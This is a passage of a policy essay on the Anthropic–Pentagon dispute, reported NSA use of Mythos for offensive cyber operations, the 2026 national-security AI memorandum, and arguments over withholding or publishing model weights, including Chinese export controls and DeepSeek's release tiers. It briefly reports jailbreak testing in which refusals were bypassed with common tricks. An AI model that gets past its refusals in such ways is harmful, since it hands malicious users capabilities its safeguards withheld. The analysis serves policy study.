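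On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though that is limited evidence for a forecast.

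### What the NSA reportedly did with Mythos

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it apparently kept using Mythos Preview, the blacklisted company's best model. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* attributes this to two unnamed sources, one of whom said that use within the department was spreading. The sources did not make clear what the NSA was using the model for.

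In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model. *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* (The Decoder) says the model could be used to break into Chinese or Iranian networks. The article names no official who confirmed any of this, and it is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations.

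If the reports are right, the US government used a temporary lead for spying. Anthropic wouldn't have broken its own rules by helping, because its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking. The Pentagon has more to explain, because it was telling judges that it couldn't trust Anthropic while one of its own agencies relied on the company's model and staff.

### The June order and memorandum

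On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the hacking abilities of frontier models. On 5 June a memorandum on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies replaced one the Biden administration issued in October 2024. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) discusses the order and the new memorandum together. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift from prioritizing caution to prioritizing speed.

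Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay". They must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change a system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

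The memorandum also prohibits national security agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC thinks the document only "pays lip service" to civil liberties, in EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That may be too harsh, since the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting these liberties. But it leaves open the question that Anthropic had raised, which was about surveillance that is lawful only because nobody foresaw AI. It also gives nobody a new right to sue. (Such documents usually include that clause, and people can still rely on the Constitution and existing laws.)

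Some of the memorandum fits Davidson and colleagues' advice. It requires agencies to use several suppliers, test their systems and set rules for their own use. However, it also removes a possible obstacle to abuse, a supplier's ability to switch off its model. The memorandum requires systems to respect the chain of command, which it defines as authority exercised for "a lawful objective". A model built on that definition should refuse an order to close the legislature. Whether it would refuse depends on its training and testing, much of which will be secret.

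The Pentagon had 90 days to revise its rules on autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the revision might radically change American policy (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

Adopting AI quickly carries risks even if everyone obeys the law. Ondrejka, whose company sells planning software to the military, supports the memorandum but warns that planning systems fail in ways that are hard to notice. A model might be confidently wrong about an enemy's options, and officers might discover this only in a crisis. The memorandum calls for a place to test such systems, but only if money is available. The deadlines for adopting AI don't have that condition, so new models could reach commanders before the tests are ready.

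### Who gets access inside the state

Access to a model can differ within a government, and even within one agency. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 24 June 2026) reports that some NSA staff lost access to the model, which others in the agency could presumably still use. In the same month, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. At least for that model, part of the NSA therefore relied on access that somebody else could end.

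By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, its deputy director said (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency was also taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, though he didn't say which companies were participating.

The NSA is worth involving in testing because few organisations know as much about hacking. But it is also one of the most likely users of any dangerous abilities the tests reveal. An agency that sees every model before release could build up exclusive access without buying or stealing anything. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has less of a conflict of interest because it doesn't spy. The government could let NSA experts advise CAISI without letting them take the models back to the NSA, but the agency would then lose some of the intelligence advantage it presumably wants.

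Congress seems to have had limited influence over these arrangements. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc" while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures. Some of those measures may need to be secret, since publishing them could help attackers, but a congressional committee can review them in closed session.

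### The government's reasons

The best argument for the Pentagon is that it answers to elected officials. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a department's budget, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. If a democracy decides to use a weapon lawfully, it seems wrong for a contractor to overrule it. Amodei accepts much of this. He has said that the military makes operational decisions and that his two exceptions concern broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

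There is reason to distrust a private veto. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Right or wrong, that was a private individual's decision about another country's war. Anthropic's restrictions would probably appeal to many civil libertarians, but another supplier's might not. A company could refuse to help defend an ally because it did a lot of business with the attacker.

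In the memorandum, the White House argues that rivals are already using AI in their armed forces with little concern for human oversight or civil liberties. Soldiers need tools that still work during a war. If an opponent's drones can choose targets without waiting for an operator, a ban on doing the same could lead to more deaths, though this depends on the drones being reliable.

According to WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon still wouldn't sign a contract that ruled them out, presumably because it thinks a court or Congress should decide what counts as mass surveillance. Anthropic's answer is that the law permits too much. So the two sides could agree that the Pentagon should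 obey the law and still disagree about what the contract should rule out.

These reasons justify choosing another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. They don't explain why a contractor that did no military work should have had to stop dealing with Anthropic. A government that punishes one supplier for refusing also discourages others from raising concerns, including concerns that a model isn't ready.

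Anthropic's refusal was a weak safeguard because the Pentagon had agreements with seven AI companies by May. If a government can choose among several suppliers, the least restrictive supplier largely determines what the government can do. A law or an industry-wide standard would avoid this, and a law would also have the democratic authority that a company's terms of service lack.

### Three places to ask the question

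The Anthropic case offers some reassurance about a *democracy with working courts*, because the lawsuit made months of private emails public and pushed the government into abandoning its main claim about sabotage. But the first full ruling from any court took almost six months, and Anthropic knew from the start what the government had done to it, which people under secret surveillance usually don't. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government would intercept their own messages. In such a country, giving the government a powerful model is probably a better response to foreign hackers and terrorists than withholding one. The remaining danger comes mostly from lawful uses and secret ones, so legislators would need to update surveillance law and give inspectors outside the executive access to records of how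 agencies use the models.

If *the same state comes under emergency rule*, it keeps the same models, staff and contracts. But a contract that allows "all lawful uses" now allows anything the emergency decrees have made lawful, without being renegotiated. A fixed ban on mass surveillance would stay the same when the law changed, which is probably the best argument for Anthropic's kind of clause, even if the company could do little to enforce it.

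Courts also defer more to the government in a crisis. In April, while the US was at war with Iran, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's wartime supply of AI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This was ordinary judicial deference, but a president who governed by decree would ask for far more of it. South Korea got through its night of martial law partly because soldiers hesitated. If AI had done the soldiers' work, the country would have depended on how someone had trained it months earlier, so safeguards against a coup have to be in place before an emergency begins.

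The distinction between lawful and unlawful use does little for citizens of an authoritarian state, because the ruler writes the law. The number of people needed to watch them has given them a little protection. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of about 16 million, or one for every 180 people, as well as a large network of informers. Software that reads messages and monitors cameras could cover more people with far fewer staff, and it would not take pity on someone and lose their file, as a human officer might.

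The same government might also benefit this citizen by using AI to protect her hospital from ransomware. But an open-weight model might help her more, because she could run it on her own computer without anyone recording her questions, though she would still have far less AI capability than a state with data centres.

A person living under a repressive government can't count on democracies to show restraint. Keeping the best models under American control may deny her government a tool for repression, but it gives her no say in how the US government uses them. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, and its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, which could include her messages.

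## Whether to withhold models, share them or prepare for their spread

A government that keeps a powerful model from criminals usually keeps it from small firms, hospitals and its critics too. Publishing the weights makes the model available to all of these groups, including criminals. Preparing for the model's spread costs money now and may guard against harm that would never have happened. Supporters of these policies disagree mainly about how long anyone can keep a model from people who would misuse it, and about who else must go without it in the meantime.

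### Treating chips like enriched uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states much as they keep nuclear material from them. (To restrain superpowers, which already have chips and engineers, they rely on the threat of sabotage.)

Hendrycks and colleagues would start with the chips. Sellers of high-end AI chips would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers, and even trusted buyers would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also calculate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and switch itself off if it was in the wrong country. They don't expect these measures to catch every smuggler.

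One proposal is for AI companies to protect model weights well enough to prevent theft by well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not by the most capable states. Stopping those states could take years and drive away foreign staff, and Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. On this view, publishing weights could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons. The proposal therefore includes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

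Companies could still offer such a model as a service with refusals, filters and identity checks, and give verified virologists fuller access. If someone used the model to cause great harm, the law would presume that the developer was partly responsible.

The comparison with uranium works best for chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make well, but it has limits even there. Physics largely fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, but the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so controls that cover only the largest data centres today would soon have to cover much smaller ones. Chips also have many more ordinary uses than highly enriched uranium.

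Weights are much less like uranium. Stolen uranium leaves a gap in somebody's inventory, whereas a thief can copy weights almost for free and leave the original in place. Hendrycks and colleagues make a closer comparison when they liken published weights to a "cookbook" for biological weapons. But a bomb design is useless without uranium, while anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can rent the servers to run it. Chip controls are therefore better at stopping a hostile group from training a frontier model than from running one that somebody else has published.

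American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

The proposed ban on publishing expert virology models could still work for a while, because few developers could train such a model. It would fail as soon as one of them published theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation isn't permanent, and want governments to use the delay to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen infrastructure.

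### The case for publishing weights

The main industry statement in favour of publishing models is an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and that customers who run their own models can't be locked in to one supplier. They also argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which could be breached or go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect.

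The events of June 2026 support the last argument. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the US government's order, everyone who depended on them lost access. Nobody could have switched off copies that people had already downloaded. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

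The signatories' comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When a programmer finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers can fix it and most users eventually install the new version. If someone finds that a published model is dangerously good at virology, releasing a safer version doesn't remove the copies that malicious actors already have. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights, but they don't propose a capability level at which developers should stop publishing.

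Some of them also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that companies such as Nvidia would sell more chips if open models were more widely used. OpenAI and Google signed while keeping their strongest models closed, so signing committed them to very little.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restriction a greater danger at present than open models. It worries about innovation, and about a top-down system in which a government could interfere with access to information. That worry is reasonable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Its security argument is weaker. It cites a study in which open models reached more than 90 percent of closed models' performance, but models with similar average performance can still differ greatly on the hardest and most dangerous tasks. It also uses the attack on Hugging Face to show the value of open models, but wrongly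 attributes the attack to Claude instead of OpenAI's models.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* makes a more specific proposal. Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%. If American companies stopped publishing, many users would presumably download more Chinese models, which may have weaker safeguards. In a 2025 test by CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to bypass refusals, compared with 8% for American models.

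The leading American laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute would support the exemption if they agreed to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. It admits that the room for such releases may be narrow, because a model has to be good enough to beat its Chinese rivals but still safe to publish. A model only slightly better than those already freely available adds little risk. But each release becomes the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could still end with a dangerous model.

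In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, since more people could use and build on the technology. In the long term, sharing source code and scientific results could narrow the gap between competitors just as someone was about to build very advanced AI. A developer with only a small lead might then be unable to take any safety measure that caused a delay without being overtaken. Openness could also make it harder for one group to monopolise AI, so he didn't conclude that secrecy was better overall.

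He was more positive about openness about safety methods and developers' goals, which he thought was plausibly good in both the short and long term. A company can, for example, publish a way to detect hidden loyalties without publishing the model it tested. The industry letter mostly discusses sharing weights, and an argument for one kind of openness doesn't always apply to another.

### The case for preparing

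Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies AI policy, argued in 2025 that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to misuse. The cost of reaching a given capability falls so fast that a government trying to keep it scarce would have to control more and more people's computers. In Pilz and colleagues' example, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $600,000 four years later. Ordinary regulation can cover the few companies able to spend $100 million, but monitoring everyone who can spend $600,000 would require far more intrusive surveillance.

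Toner suggests using the capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, to prepare for its spread. She calls these periods "adaptation buffers". Developers and governments would look for dangerous abilities in the newest models and warn the people who need to prepare, on the assumption that everyone will have those abilities before long.

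In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference depends on who receives the email and what the sender does next. An email provider can see that the same account has written to 10,000 strangers, and a bank can stop a fraudulent payment. These defences also work when someone has removed a model's refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that nonproliferation is brittle, because a society that has relied on it may be unprepared when it fails.

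Their argument assumes that AI will change the world gradually enough for institutions to respond. That assumption seems right for fraud and plausible for much hacking, though volunteers who maintain open-source software have been slow to fix known flaws even with months of warning. It is least convincing for a model that could help a small group start a pandemic.

Somebody also has to pay for vaccines, masks and patched routers, however much time there is to prepare. Companies rarely profit from protecting the general public, so most of the money would have to come from governments, which may prefer a ban because it costs them less.

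Toner is closer to Hendrycks and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. Both expect capabilities to spread eventually and want the world to be ready. They disagree about how much control is worth accepting to delay that spread for longer.

### Who withholding delays

Commey's model helps to value the delay from withholding an AI model's weights. Suppose that if the weights were published today, an adversary would immediately start using them to do harm at a steady rate. If the developer withholds them, the adversary has to steal, copy or build a substitute. In Commey's model, the adversary succeeds at a constant rate λ per year, so this takes 1/λ years on average. Future harm counts for less than present harm, at a discount rate ρ.

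Harm that starts after T years is worth e^(−ρT) times as much as harm that starts today. Averaged over the possible values of T, this comes to

λ / (λ + ρ).

That is the share of the harm that remains despite withholding. If ρ = 0.1 a year and an adversary needs six months on average (λ = 2), the share is 2/2.1, or 95%, so withholding removes about 5% of the harm. If the adversary needs five years on average (λ = 0.2), withholding removes 33%.

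The percentages are low partly because the calculation assumes the harm would otherwise go on indefinitely. A six-month delay prevents roughly six months of harm, which is a small share of a problem that lasts decades but a large share of one that defenders would soon have solved. If better defences also shrank the harm by about 63% a year, whether or not the adversary had the model yet, ρ would increase by 1.

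| Average time the adversary needs | Share of harm removed if defences don't improve | Share removed if defences improve quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 35% |
| 1 year | 9% | 52% |
| 5 years | 33% | 85% |

The numbers in the table are illustrative. In his main example, Commey uses a discount rate of 0.35, so a six-month delay removes 15% of the harm. Steady harm describes fraud better than it describes a single pandemic, so he adds a separate one-time loss for irreversible harm.

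Withholding a model delays defenders as well as adversaries. If an adversary finds a substitute faster than defenders do, withholding gives the adversary an advantage it wouldn't have if everyone got the model at once. In Commey's main example, a sophisticated adversary needs about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders need 1.43. A spy agency can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, which a small hospital can't or won't do.

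His threshold result says when this becomes a reason to publish. Let H be the harm the adversary would do if it had the model from today. Let N be the net value of everything else that publishing changes, meaning the gains to defenders and ordinary users, minus misuse by less capable criminals and any irreversible losses. Written this way, publishing is better than withholding when

N > H × ρ / (λ + ρ),

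or in words, when the net benefits exceed the harm that withholding would prevent. If H is 100 points, N is 20 and ρ is 0.1, the two sides are equal at λ = 0.4. The developer should then publish if the adversary would need less than 2.5 years on average, and withhold if it would need longer.

If N is zero or negative, there is no threshold, and the developer should withhold the model however fast the adversary is. This could easily happen, because many criminals cannot steal or distil a frontier model. Withholding might delay them for years, so publication gives them almost the full benefit. If their misuse in the example rose by 25 points, N would fall to −5. If N is above 100, the developer should publish even if the adversary would never get the model otherwise.

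Publishing can also help the adversary more than the defenders if only the defenders have good substitutes. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need eight months on average to get a substitute and the adversary needs five years. Publication then raises the adversary's expected capability a year later by 3.7 times as much as it raises the defenders'.

The threshold formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to capability, that access is all or nothing, and that a sophisticated adversary can strip out a published model's safeguards. Its least realistic assumption is that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, both often get one on the same day, when another laboratory publishes its weights. Commey acknowledges that his model rules out such common shocks. They make withholding less unfair to defenders than his model implies, though defenders may still take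 longer to put the newly released AI to use.

Commey also ran a more elaborate version that compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, giving defenders a head start before publication in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. He warns that these percentages aren't probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, the figure for keeping the model closed rises to 32.3%, almost level with publishing with safeguards. The results therefore don't favour openness in general, but they do show that a developer that withholds a model for safety reasons should be able to say whom it expects to delay and for how long.

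A developer's preference for withholding or sharing a model is poor evidence of which is safer, because the company may have a commercial reason for whichever choice it calls safe. Keeping a model closed protects subscription income, and publishing one can undercut a competitor.

### Chinese developers begin to hold back

Chinese laboratories have published most of the strongest open-weight models, so their decisions largely determine how soon criminals can get such models. In late 2026 the Chinese government and several of these laboratories began to set limits.

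On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require licences for the other 26. Ding and Anderson reported in November that the ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. According to KSL, it would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

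Developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or use.

By 20 October no published Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, and only four had reached the size threshold, including Kimi K3. None of the four came from DeepSeek, even though the hackers who used Artex had relied mainly on a DeepSeek model. Size is therefore a poor guide to danger, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test might cover smaller models, but the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

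The proposal is also milder than it sounds. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government promised easier procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). As ChinaTalk notes, the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, so the proposal could briefly speed up the spread it is meant to slow. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, though there is no evidence that the draft affected the timing.

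China's commerce ministry said it wanted to stop non-state groups and other malicious actors from attacking infrastructure and government systems. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. Both could be true, because a licensing system can keep hacking tools from criminals while leaving them available to the government that issues the licences.

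Some companies also reduced their models' hacking abilities before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent did with Hy4, which came out in November. But a weakened model can still be stronger than its predecessor, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. This lets Alibaba control who uses the model, but it also means customers have to pay Alibaba instead of running the model themselves, so safety may not have been the only reason.

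On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy under which it may not release the weights of every future model. It rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Inc. Russia describes three levels:

| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Behind the best open models | Standard checks |
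| L2 | Level with or ahead of the best open models, but behind the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or ahead of the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't show that margin, it can delay the release, publish a different version or limit certain abilities. It decides separately whether to offer the model as a service. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek plans to test models with the service's protections switched off, which is sensible because those protections don't come with the weights. DeepSeek hasn't said it will withhold any particular model.

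The levels depend on what other companies have done, not on a fixed amount of danger. If DeepSeek stays six months behind the best closed models in every risk area, it will never reach L3 and the strictest rule will never apply, even if its models become good enough to help someone make a biological weapon. The policy also leaves the final judgement to DeepSeek, which gains users by publishing its models.

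### Is spread inevitable?

Tom Uren and others think the debate about restricting models is already out of date because these abilities will spread anyway. Events in China suggest that this is only partly true. Several laboratories in two countries can train models close to the frontier, and cheaper training will let more do so. Stopping that would require controls that neither government has proposed. But someone has to decide to publish each set of weights, and the short lag before criminals get these abilities has depended on a few companies repeatedly deciding to publish.

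Withholding a few models wouldn't change much if another laboratory published a similar one. Suppose five laboratories have similar models and each is 80% likely to withhold its weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all five withhold is 0.8^5, or 33%. If one government decides for all of them and is 80% likely to refuse, the chance that all five are withheld is 80%. So a licensing rule could matter more than the policies of Alibaba or DeepSeek, provided the government refuses licences. If it approved open-source models automatically, the companies would still be making the decision.

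If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models and ordinary criminals had to wait five years for new capabilities instead of six months, withholding would remove 33% of the harm instead of 5%, even if defences didn't improve. States would lose much less, because they can train their own models or steal someone else's. Criminals would still have accounts on paid services, and even a complete halt would only affect capabilities that open models don't have yet, because nobody could recall the models already published.

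Hendrycks and colleagues expected rival powers to find a shared interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and the commerce ministry's stated reasons fit that expectation. But American policy could work against this shared interest. Part of the argument for publishing American weights is that users would otherwise turn to Chinese ones. If Chinese companies do publish less, that argument becomes weaker for the most capable models. An American company that published such a model anyway could then give criminals a capability they would no longer get from China.
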